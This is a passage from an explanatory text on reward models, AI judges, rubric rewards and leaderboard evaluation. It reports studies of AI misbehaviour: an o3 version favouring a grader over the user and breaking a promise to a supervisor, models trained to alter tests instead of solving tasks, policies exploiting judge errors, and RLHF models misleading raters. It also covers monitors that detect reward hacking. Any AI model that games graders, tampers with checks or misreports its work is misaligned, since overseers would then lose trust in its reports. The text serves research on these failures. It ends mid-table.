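If reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal an overrated response. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: by averaging them, by taking the lowest, and by subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average.

Suppose four reward models score a response 3 and a fifth scores it −1, while all five score a second response 2. The first response has the higher average, 2.2 to 2. The second wins if we use the lowest score (2 to −1) or subtract half the variance from the average (2 to 0.9). These two cautious rules avoid a response that only some of the models rate highly.

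With a gold reward model as the standard and 25 percent of labels reversed, the plain average overoptimized in best-of-N, but the cautious rules did not, even with 12,500 samples. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, removed it with no notable loss of performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues had less success with ensembles of reward models trained on human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and trained five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more, and sometimes all gave high scores to responses that models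 from other runs scored much lower. Ensembles with separately pretrained members therefore worked better, but pretraining several models is expensive.

They also had to handle each reward model's arbitrary zero point for each prompt. Without a common zero, the lowest score may come from the model whose scores all happen to be low. During reward model training, they added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

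No way of combining the scores helps when all the models make the same mistake. The ensembles still led to wordy summaries and to assistants that overused stock answer formats. Shared mistakes probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which affects each trained model a little differently, whereas real raters' shared tastes bias every model in the same direction.

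### Fresh labels on current responses

In Atari, continued labelling prevented the collapse seen with frozen reward models. Anthropic's researchers tested this on a language model, using two datasets of equal size. One contained about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other was split equally between comparisons of responses from those models, from best-of-N selection and from policies already trained with RLHF. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Since the datasets were the same size, the benefit came from which responses the raters had compared. The labels get harder to predict as the policy improves. The final reward model's accuracy was 74 percent on responses from the early models, 70 percent on those from best-of-N selection and 67 percent on those from the RLHF policies.

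Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that if a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $b\,d \log k$. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and $d = 8$, one round gives a gold score of 3.8 and four rounds give 6.6. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Fresh labels can't correct errors that raters don't notice. They also don't remove the random errors described at the start of this section, which lower $a$ rather than raise $b$.

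### Models that reason about the grader

A policy can fail in any of these ways without representing the reward process. For example, longer answers score higher, so training makes them more common. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once models were capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a step in this direction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They call a model more reward-seeking the more its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader, the process that scores its outputs. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. In its written reasoning, the model set aside the user's request in favour of the grader.

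Such reasoning isn't a reliable measure, because a model can act on information about the grader without writing it down. Ordinary tests don't help either, since a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore separated the two:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. A second set reverses the two preferences.
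2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and the users favour, never how an AI model behaves.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far the coding style followed the grader's preference.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the other side was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the results changed comparatively little over training.

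Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version was therefore most honest when the documents said the leadership wanted the task finished no matter what.

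Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problem. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to alter them.

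The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run and mostly short programming tasks. The documents also described an automatic code grader, not a reward model fitted to human judgments, so it is unclear whether RLHF has the same effect. If it does, fresh labels may help less than the earlier experiments suggest. Højmark and colleagues expect that penalizing a reward-seeking model for bad behaviour may change only what it has learned about the grader, not its tendency to follow the grader.

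## Do written rubrics and AI judges make better rewards?

A Bradley–Terry reward model outputs a score without a reason, so a developer can't tell whether a response scored highly because it was accurate or because it was long. Since about 2024, many developers have replaced this score with a reward from an AI judge, a language model that writes an assessment or marks a list of criteria. In several comparisons from 2025 and 2026, policies trained this way beat policies trained on a judge's rating alone. But they also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes and the gaps in the criteria.

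### Why developers wanted more than a score

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Writing-Zero* that creative-writing policies trained on an ordinary reward model often added long explanations of how well the text met the user's request, even when it didn't. According to Lambert, rubrics came out of attempts in late 2024 and 2025 to give prompts without a checkable answer something close to the automatic checks used in mathematics and programming.

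The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to turn their implicit sense of quality into explicit criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade qualities such as clarity on a scale, from atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. Most of the experiments below use yes-or-no criteria.

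### Judges that write before they score

Jia and colleagues built a generative reward model, a language model that produces its assessment as text. It reads a prompt and two responses, writes principles for judging that pair, writes a critique based on those principles, and then scores each response from 0 to 10.

The researchers first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet assess 1,000 pairs of writing samples with recorded preferences, showing it each pair in both orders. Claude gave whichever sample came first the higher score about 60 percent of the time. They therefore kept only the 500 pairs on which Claude matched the recorded preference in both orders, and trained their model to imitate those assessments. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred sample higher and −1 for scoring it lower. A lead of less than two points earned proportionally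 less, so a lead of 7 to 6 earned 0.5.

Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses would take 120 judgments. To save computation, the researchers picked one response at random as a reference and compared the others with it, which takes 15 judgments. A response earned a reward of 1 if it beat the reference and −1 if it didn't. The policy's score on an evaluation reward model rose throughout training, and the researchers found the policy more resistant to reward hacking than one trained on an ordinary reward model.

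### Scoring a response against a rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

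The table applies their rubric to two invented answers. The long answer calculates 780 units from the patient's test results and recommends the full dose without any warning. The short answer recommends 150 units and explains the risk of giving more, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 | No | Yes |
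| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the condition is severe and needs caution | 2 | No | No |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | Yes | No |

One way to combine the marks is the formula used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*:

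$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is a criterion's weight, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. A response therefore earns credit for meeting desirable criteria and for avoiding undesirable ones. The absolute values of the weights add up to 23, so the long answer scores (5 + 3)/23 ≈ 0.35 and the short answer scores (5 + 4 + 1)/23 ≈ 0.43.

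Suppose the judge instead credits the long answer for showing its calculation, overlooking that it never gives the lower dose. Its score rises to 11/23, or 0.48, and the dangerous answer wins. One lenient mark reverses the ranking, even though the rubric hasn't changed.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, but a developer can no longer trace the score to individual criteria.

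### Where human judgment enters

With rubrics, people spend less time comparing responses and more time deciding what a good response should contain. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Six experts in travel planning and academic writing wrote the criteria for *ARISE-RL* (2026). Each criterion had to be a single statement that somebody could check independently.

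Experts are expensive, so language models write most of the rubrics used for training. Gunjal and colleagues had models turn reference answers into 7 to 20 criteria per question, which keeps some expert judgment in the rubric if the reference answer is good.

Somebody also has to set a weight for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues chose 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common mistakes. In a separate test, removing these importance labels raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent, so the labels don't appear to have helped. Weights can also change by accident, because listing the same requirement several times makes it count for more, as Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Writer-R1*.

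In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to adding up fixed points at all. The points reflect how much a criterion should matter, but not how well it separates the responses being compared. If every response meets a 5-point criterion, for example, they all gain 5 points, which doesn't help identify the best one. They instead use a statistical model developed for exam questions, in which a neural network reads each criterion and predicts how hard it is to meet and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones.

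Finally, Mahmoud and colleagues checked AI judges' marks against about 3,200 expert marks in medicine and about as many in science. They used macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The best judges scored around 80. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that developers often use as a training judge, scored about 75.

### Gains in medicine, science and writing

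Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with several kinds of reward and tested it on another 1,000 prompts. The table also includes a model trained only to imitate expert answers.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
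| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without the reference answer, and combining the two worked best. In the main experiment, on about 20,000 medical prompts, the best rubric method achieved a relative gain of up to 31 percent over the bare rating on HealthBench. A similar experiment in science raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, by 7 percent.

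HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, and in the main experiment GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from the policy learning to produce responses that this judge scores highly. The multiple-choice questions have fixed answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy really improved.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans, using criteria that another model had extracted from published papers. A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plans against these criteria, which the model being trained couldn't see. In a 225-hour study, 25 machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the starting model's 70 percent of the time. They rated 84 percent of the criteria as necessary for a good plan.

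The experts found the new plans more thorough but more complicated. The trained model won only 36 percent of comparisons on feasibility and 44 percent on how clear the plan was to carry out. The frozen grader did not detect this problem, and its scores for cost and effort improved during training while a stronger model's got worse. The two graders' overall scores began to diverge after about 120 training steps, so the researchers used the model from step 100.

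Before Zhao and colleagues trained them, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.681 on WritingBench and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.713. After training, they scored 0.863 and 0.871. These gains don't come from the reward alone, because the models first imitated a larger model's best responses and could read a rubric before writing, both in training and in the test.

Reading the rubric can by itself greatly improve a model's score. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model before training met about 25 percent of the rubric by weight, and 75 percent when it could read the criteria first. That was far more than any version trained without seeing the criteria. Zhao and colleagues' models had less help, because in the test they read criteria predicted by another model instead of the benchmark's own.

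Rubric training doesn't always make responses longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a policy trained to follow complex instructions improved its average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795, while its responses became a third shorter. Style and format improved most, and some factual criteria remained unmet. The 81 prompts used to measure this gain were also used to choose the best version of the policy, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

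### Training on a weak or a strong judge

Mahmoud, Gunjal and colleagues tested how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

They tested with a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel marked the same responses against the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the judges. Before the policies were trained, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent in both.

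Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

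Under the weak judge, almost two thirds of the new medical credits were false by the end of training, according to the whole panel. This rate covers only new credits, not the total score, so it can also rise because the policy is running out of real improvements. The panel's own score for this policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of training and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising.

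The pattern was similar on HealthBench, with a different grader and human-written rubrics. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak judge also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

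Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the panel can also be wrong. Its members' marks were hardly closer to the experts' marks than GPT-OSS-120B's were. Some of the credits the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore have been correct, although this is less likely because all three models had to agree.

### Three kinds of judge error

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain why the judge was wrong in each of 53,447 false credits, then sorted the explanations into three groups. The examples here use the bicarbonate rubric.

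- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0 percent).** The criterion has several parts, and the response meets only some of them. A judge might credit a response for the calculation even though it never gives the lower dose.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6 percent).** The response recommends 150 units without explaining why, and the judge fills in the explanation itself.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4 percent).** The response covers the right topic or a related idea but doesn't make the required claim. A judge might accept a general discussion of bicarbonate doses in place of a recommendation.

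The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds. Splitting compound criteria into single statements, as the *ARISE-RL* instructions require, should help with the first kind of error.

### Why graders without the rubric preferred the original model

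A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained under the strong judge with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it did not. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

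| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Criteria of this kind carried about 90 percent of the weight, while those for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried less than 9 percent. It is fairly easy to list what a good answer should include, but much harder to list every way an answer can mislead or go off topic.

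A policy can meet more of the first kind of criterion by writing more. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Responses went from meeting 27.6 percent of these criteria to 42.5 percent, while the share they met for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Longer responses also contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers didn't train on a more balanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

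The graders without the rubric were AI models, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the original. They also had instructions to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one, which disadvantaged the trained policy. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

By contrast, experts in Goel and colleagues' study preferred the trained model. Its training limited plans to 750 words and credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also passed seven general checks, including one for overlooked flaws. These rules may have prevented the kind of padding seen in the medical answers, but the two tasks are too different to be sure.

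### Changing the criteria during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, attribute part of the problem to rewarding the same criteria at every step. Many rubrics repeat general criteria such as "well-organized", and a policy that learns a shortcut for satisfying one of these gets the reward on every prompt that uses it. To counter this, they leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

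They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to check quality on other benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping about half the criteria raised the average late-training score from 28.2 to 30.1 on HealthBench-Hard, and from 50.4 to 57.4 on the science benchmark ResearchQA.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the policy trained on full rubrics peaked at 67.5 around step 200 and then lost 21.5 points, while the policy trained with dropout peaked at 69.8 and lost 16.4. Stopping the full-rubric training near its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout, so dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is.

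Random dropout works less well when several criteria cover the same requirement. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes new criteria for every pair of responses. It first lists the important differences between the two, then chooses weighted criteria that address them. It marks each criterion from −2 to 2 according to which response is better, and a program averages the marks. If one response is padded, the judge can add a criterion about padding, whereas a fixed rubric would include one only if its writer had anticipated the problem.

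A written guide controls how the judge chooses criteria. The researchers improved the guide by trying many edits and keeping those that made the judge's choices best match about 2,000 human-labelled preferences. For specialized subjects, experts reviewed the changes. The judge model needs no training.

Policies trained with this system averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for an ordinary reward model. Scoring each response separately under the same guide gave 69.4, so most of the gain came from comparing responses in pairs. One benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, accounted for about 70 percent of the total gain. These final scores don't show whether the policies exploited the judge less.

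*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training starts, arguing that rubrics updated during training can respond only to exploits the policy has already found. It simulates how a policy might exploit a rubric and changes the criteria to catch the resulting flaws.

### Detecting exploitation

A developer who can't afford a panel of frontier models needs another way to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that uses only the policy and the rubric. They sample responses while the policy can read the rubric, then measure how much less likely the policy would be to write the same responses without it. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria.

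Under the weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking in the middle of training, although the judge's score kept rising. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. However, the test can't detect a badly designed rubric, because it measures progress on the rubric's own criteria.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which the judge's bias is known. They add 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response has a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. Because they record the ordinary score separately, they can see when the policy starts to increase its bonus at the expense of quality.

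They tested each bias on medical questions and on instruction following, and the policy exploited six of the eight combinations. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature was already more common in good responses, probably because training on quality also made the feature more common. A policy rewarded for praising itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

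Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent that searches training logs for the step where exploitation began. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the size of the bonus. The agent compares early and late responses, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and then looks for when this started. Over the six runs, the best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps, compared with 198 to 420 for general coding agents. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six cases. Each run had only one added bias, and the researchers have not yet tested the agent on several at once.

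## How is the finished policy judged when no score exists?

A high training reward is poor evidence that a finished policy is good, because the policy may have learned to exploit the reward function. For open-ended tasks, developers can instead ask people to compare the policy's outputs with another system's, enter the policy on a public leaderboard, use an AI judge, or have experts grade its work. But these tests also rely on judgments, which can contain the same errors as the judgments used to learn the reward.

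### What 200 votes can show

In a blind comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt in random order, without knowing which system wrote which. Suppose a policy wins 110 of 200 such votes, a win rate of 55 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is

$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.55 \pm 0.07$$

The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 62 percent, so the policy may be no better than its rival. If the observed win rate stayed the same, the interval would exclude 50 percent after about 380 votes. A test that detects a true win rate of 55 percent four times out of five needs about 780 votes.

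The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. If ten raters cast 20 votes each, a rater who likes long answers affects 20 votes at once. With $m$ votes per rater and a correlation of $\rho$ between two votes by the same rater, $n$ votes are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 200 votes to about 103 and widens the interval to 10 points either way.

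The win rate depends on how we count ties. With 80 wins, 60 losses and 60 ties, it is 57 percent if we drop the ties and 55 percent if we count each as half a win.

Win rates can also hide rare failures. A policy that gives slightly nicer answers to most prompts but dangerous advice on one prompt in 1,000 would probably win the comparison. A test with 200 prompts would have an 82 percent chance of missing the dangerous advice entirely.

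### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

A win rate depends on the opponent, so win rates against different baselines aren't comparable. The BASALT organizers solved this by rating all entries on one scale, and Chatbot Arena does the same for language models with votes from the public. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

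The site, which opened in 2023, fits a Bradley–Terry model with one score $s$ per model to all the votes. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64 percent of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins 52 percent. If model A is 100 points above model B and B is 100 points above model C, the formula predicts that A beats C 76 percent of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. This prediction assumes that a single score per model can describe the votes, that chains of matches connect all the models, and that each model's votes are a fair sample.

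Visitors have an advantage over hired raters because they wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. But they don't have to check whether an answer is true. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that developers may overfit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million votes and 243 models and argued that the ranking favoured a few large companies, which could test many versions of a model anonymously and publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

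Publishing only the best of several noisy ratings inflates the result, for the same reason that a best-of-N winner's reward score is inflated. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

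LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap. This is true, since each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way and chance often produces a gap of 17. But a company that could keep only the higher rating would still have gained four places.

How much companies gain this way is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but had to assume how much the versions vary. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as people vote on the released model. A rough calculation supports LMArena's lower figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the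 best of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average.

That calculation accounts only for luck. If the versions really differ, private testing also finds the one that Arena voters like best. LMArena considers this good, because a benchmark should help developers identify their best model. Whether it is good depends on how well the voters' taste matches real quality. Fresh votes remove the luck, but they can't reveal a mismatch between taste and quality because they come from the same kind of voter.

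Companies also receive data from the site that they could train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of it and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared 29.7 percent. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8 percent for open-source models and gave 40.9 percent for all open models. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 percent. Adding them to the open-weight models gives 38.6 percent.

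To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment is not evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard and Arena results. That correlation may not hold for a model tuned to this kind of prompt, so the experiment is better evidence of overfitting to ArenaHard than to the Arena itself.

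LMArena also denied that its policy was secret or selective. It had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and it says any developer can submit as many versions as its capacity allows. It promised to mark retired models clearly, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had quietly stopped receiving votes, while the official list had 47. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena also planned to label the released model's rating "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

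### Correcting for style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings. The usual correction adds the difference in style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With ratings $r$ measured in log odds,

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(z_A - z_B)$$

Here $z$ measures a feature such as length, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature across all the votes. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, which is log odds of 0.41. If A's answers are longer and the extra length adds 0.25 to the log odds, the remaining 0.16 means A would win 54 percent of comparisons at equal length. Since 2024, LMArena has published rankings adjusted for length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists.

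Like the length adjustment for summaries, this correction can't separate useful detail from padding. It also covers only features that somebody has thought to measure. Headings are easy to count, but flattery and false confidence are harder to measure.

### AI judges

An AI judge can compare thousands of responses in the time a person needs for a few. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85 percent of comparisons, excluding ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict with the order of the answers. On the same basis, people agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. High agreement means the judge has learned people's usual preferences, which may include their mistakes.

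Zheng and colleagues also measured three biases:

- **Position.** When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65 percent of the time. Most of its inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.
- **Length.** They padded answers by repeating items of a list in different words. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9 percent of cases, but GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model did so in 91 percent.
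- **Own output.** GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and the Claude model about 25 percent higher. The researchers had too little data to be sure that this was self-preference.

These judges are now several generations old, but the creative-writing experiments described earlier still found position bias in the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Position bias is easy to reduce by having the judge compare the two answers in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. A judge from a different developer may be less biased toward the policy's style, and the panels used to detect rubric exploitation combine judges from three companies for the same reason. But judges from different companies may still all favour long answers if they were trained on similar human preferences.

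An AI judge, like a reward model, can rank whole systems well even if it makes many mistakes on single answers. ArenaHard's close match with Arena rankings therefore doesn't show that its individual verdicts are reliable.

### Experts who grade real work

Experts can notice faults that ordinary users and AI judges miss. OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval uses professional tasks such as legal briefs and sales forecasts. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, experts compared work by models and professionals without knowing which was which, and Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals in nearly all sectors. The experts could only rate one piece of work as better than, as good as, or worse than the other, so the results don't show how much correction a losing piece would need.

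The research group Epoch AI instead graded models by the standard it sets for its own staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

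A model that scores 65 percent hasn't necessarily done 65 percent of the job, because the criteria it misses may be the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected every one of these submissions or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It gave those models so little room to respond that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished write-up could easily have accepted that finding.

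A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

A top benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee acceptable work. Expert grading has limits too, because a small set of tasks can't compare models precisely. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, then with 11 tasks, as in October, the 95 percent interval around the average difference would be about 17 points either way. The tasks also reflect the needs of one research organization. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended tasks than on well-defined ones, so a different mix of tasks could change the result.

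### Why a shared error is invisible

Suppose raters slightly prefer confident answers, right or wrong, and training on their choices has made the policy more confident. If similar raters then compare the new policy with the old one, they prefer the new one for the same reason. The reward and the win rate both go up, even if the answers are no more accurate.

Hiring new raters removes only some of the errors. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT as often as the original contractors did, which was good evidence that the policy hadn't just learned the first group's personal quirks. But both groups could still have overlooked the same problems, and collecting more votes doesn't remove an error that raters share.

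Exposing an error that raters share requires comparing their approval with something that doesn't depend on it, which is possible if the question has a correct answer that the raters can't see.

### Policies that mislead their raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) applied this test to two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined the correct answers. In the second, a model wrote a program, and an average of 34 hidden tests checked whether it was correct.

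The researchers started with two language models of 7 billion parameters that had learned the tasks by imitation, and trained them further with PPO. They tried two reward models for the questions. One had learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to fit a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers instead rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests.

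People then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. The 35 raters for the questions, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had 3 minutes per question. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid raters more for correct judgments.

| Measure | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
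|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
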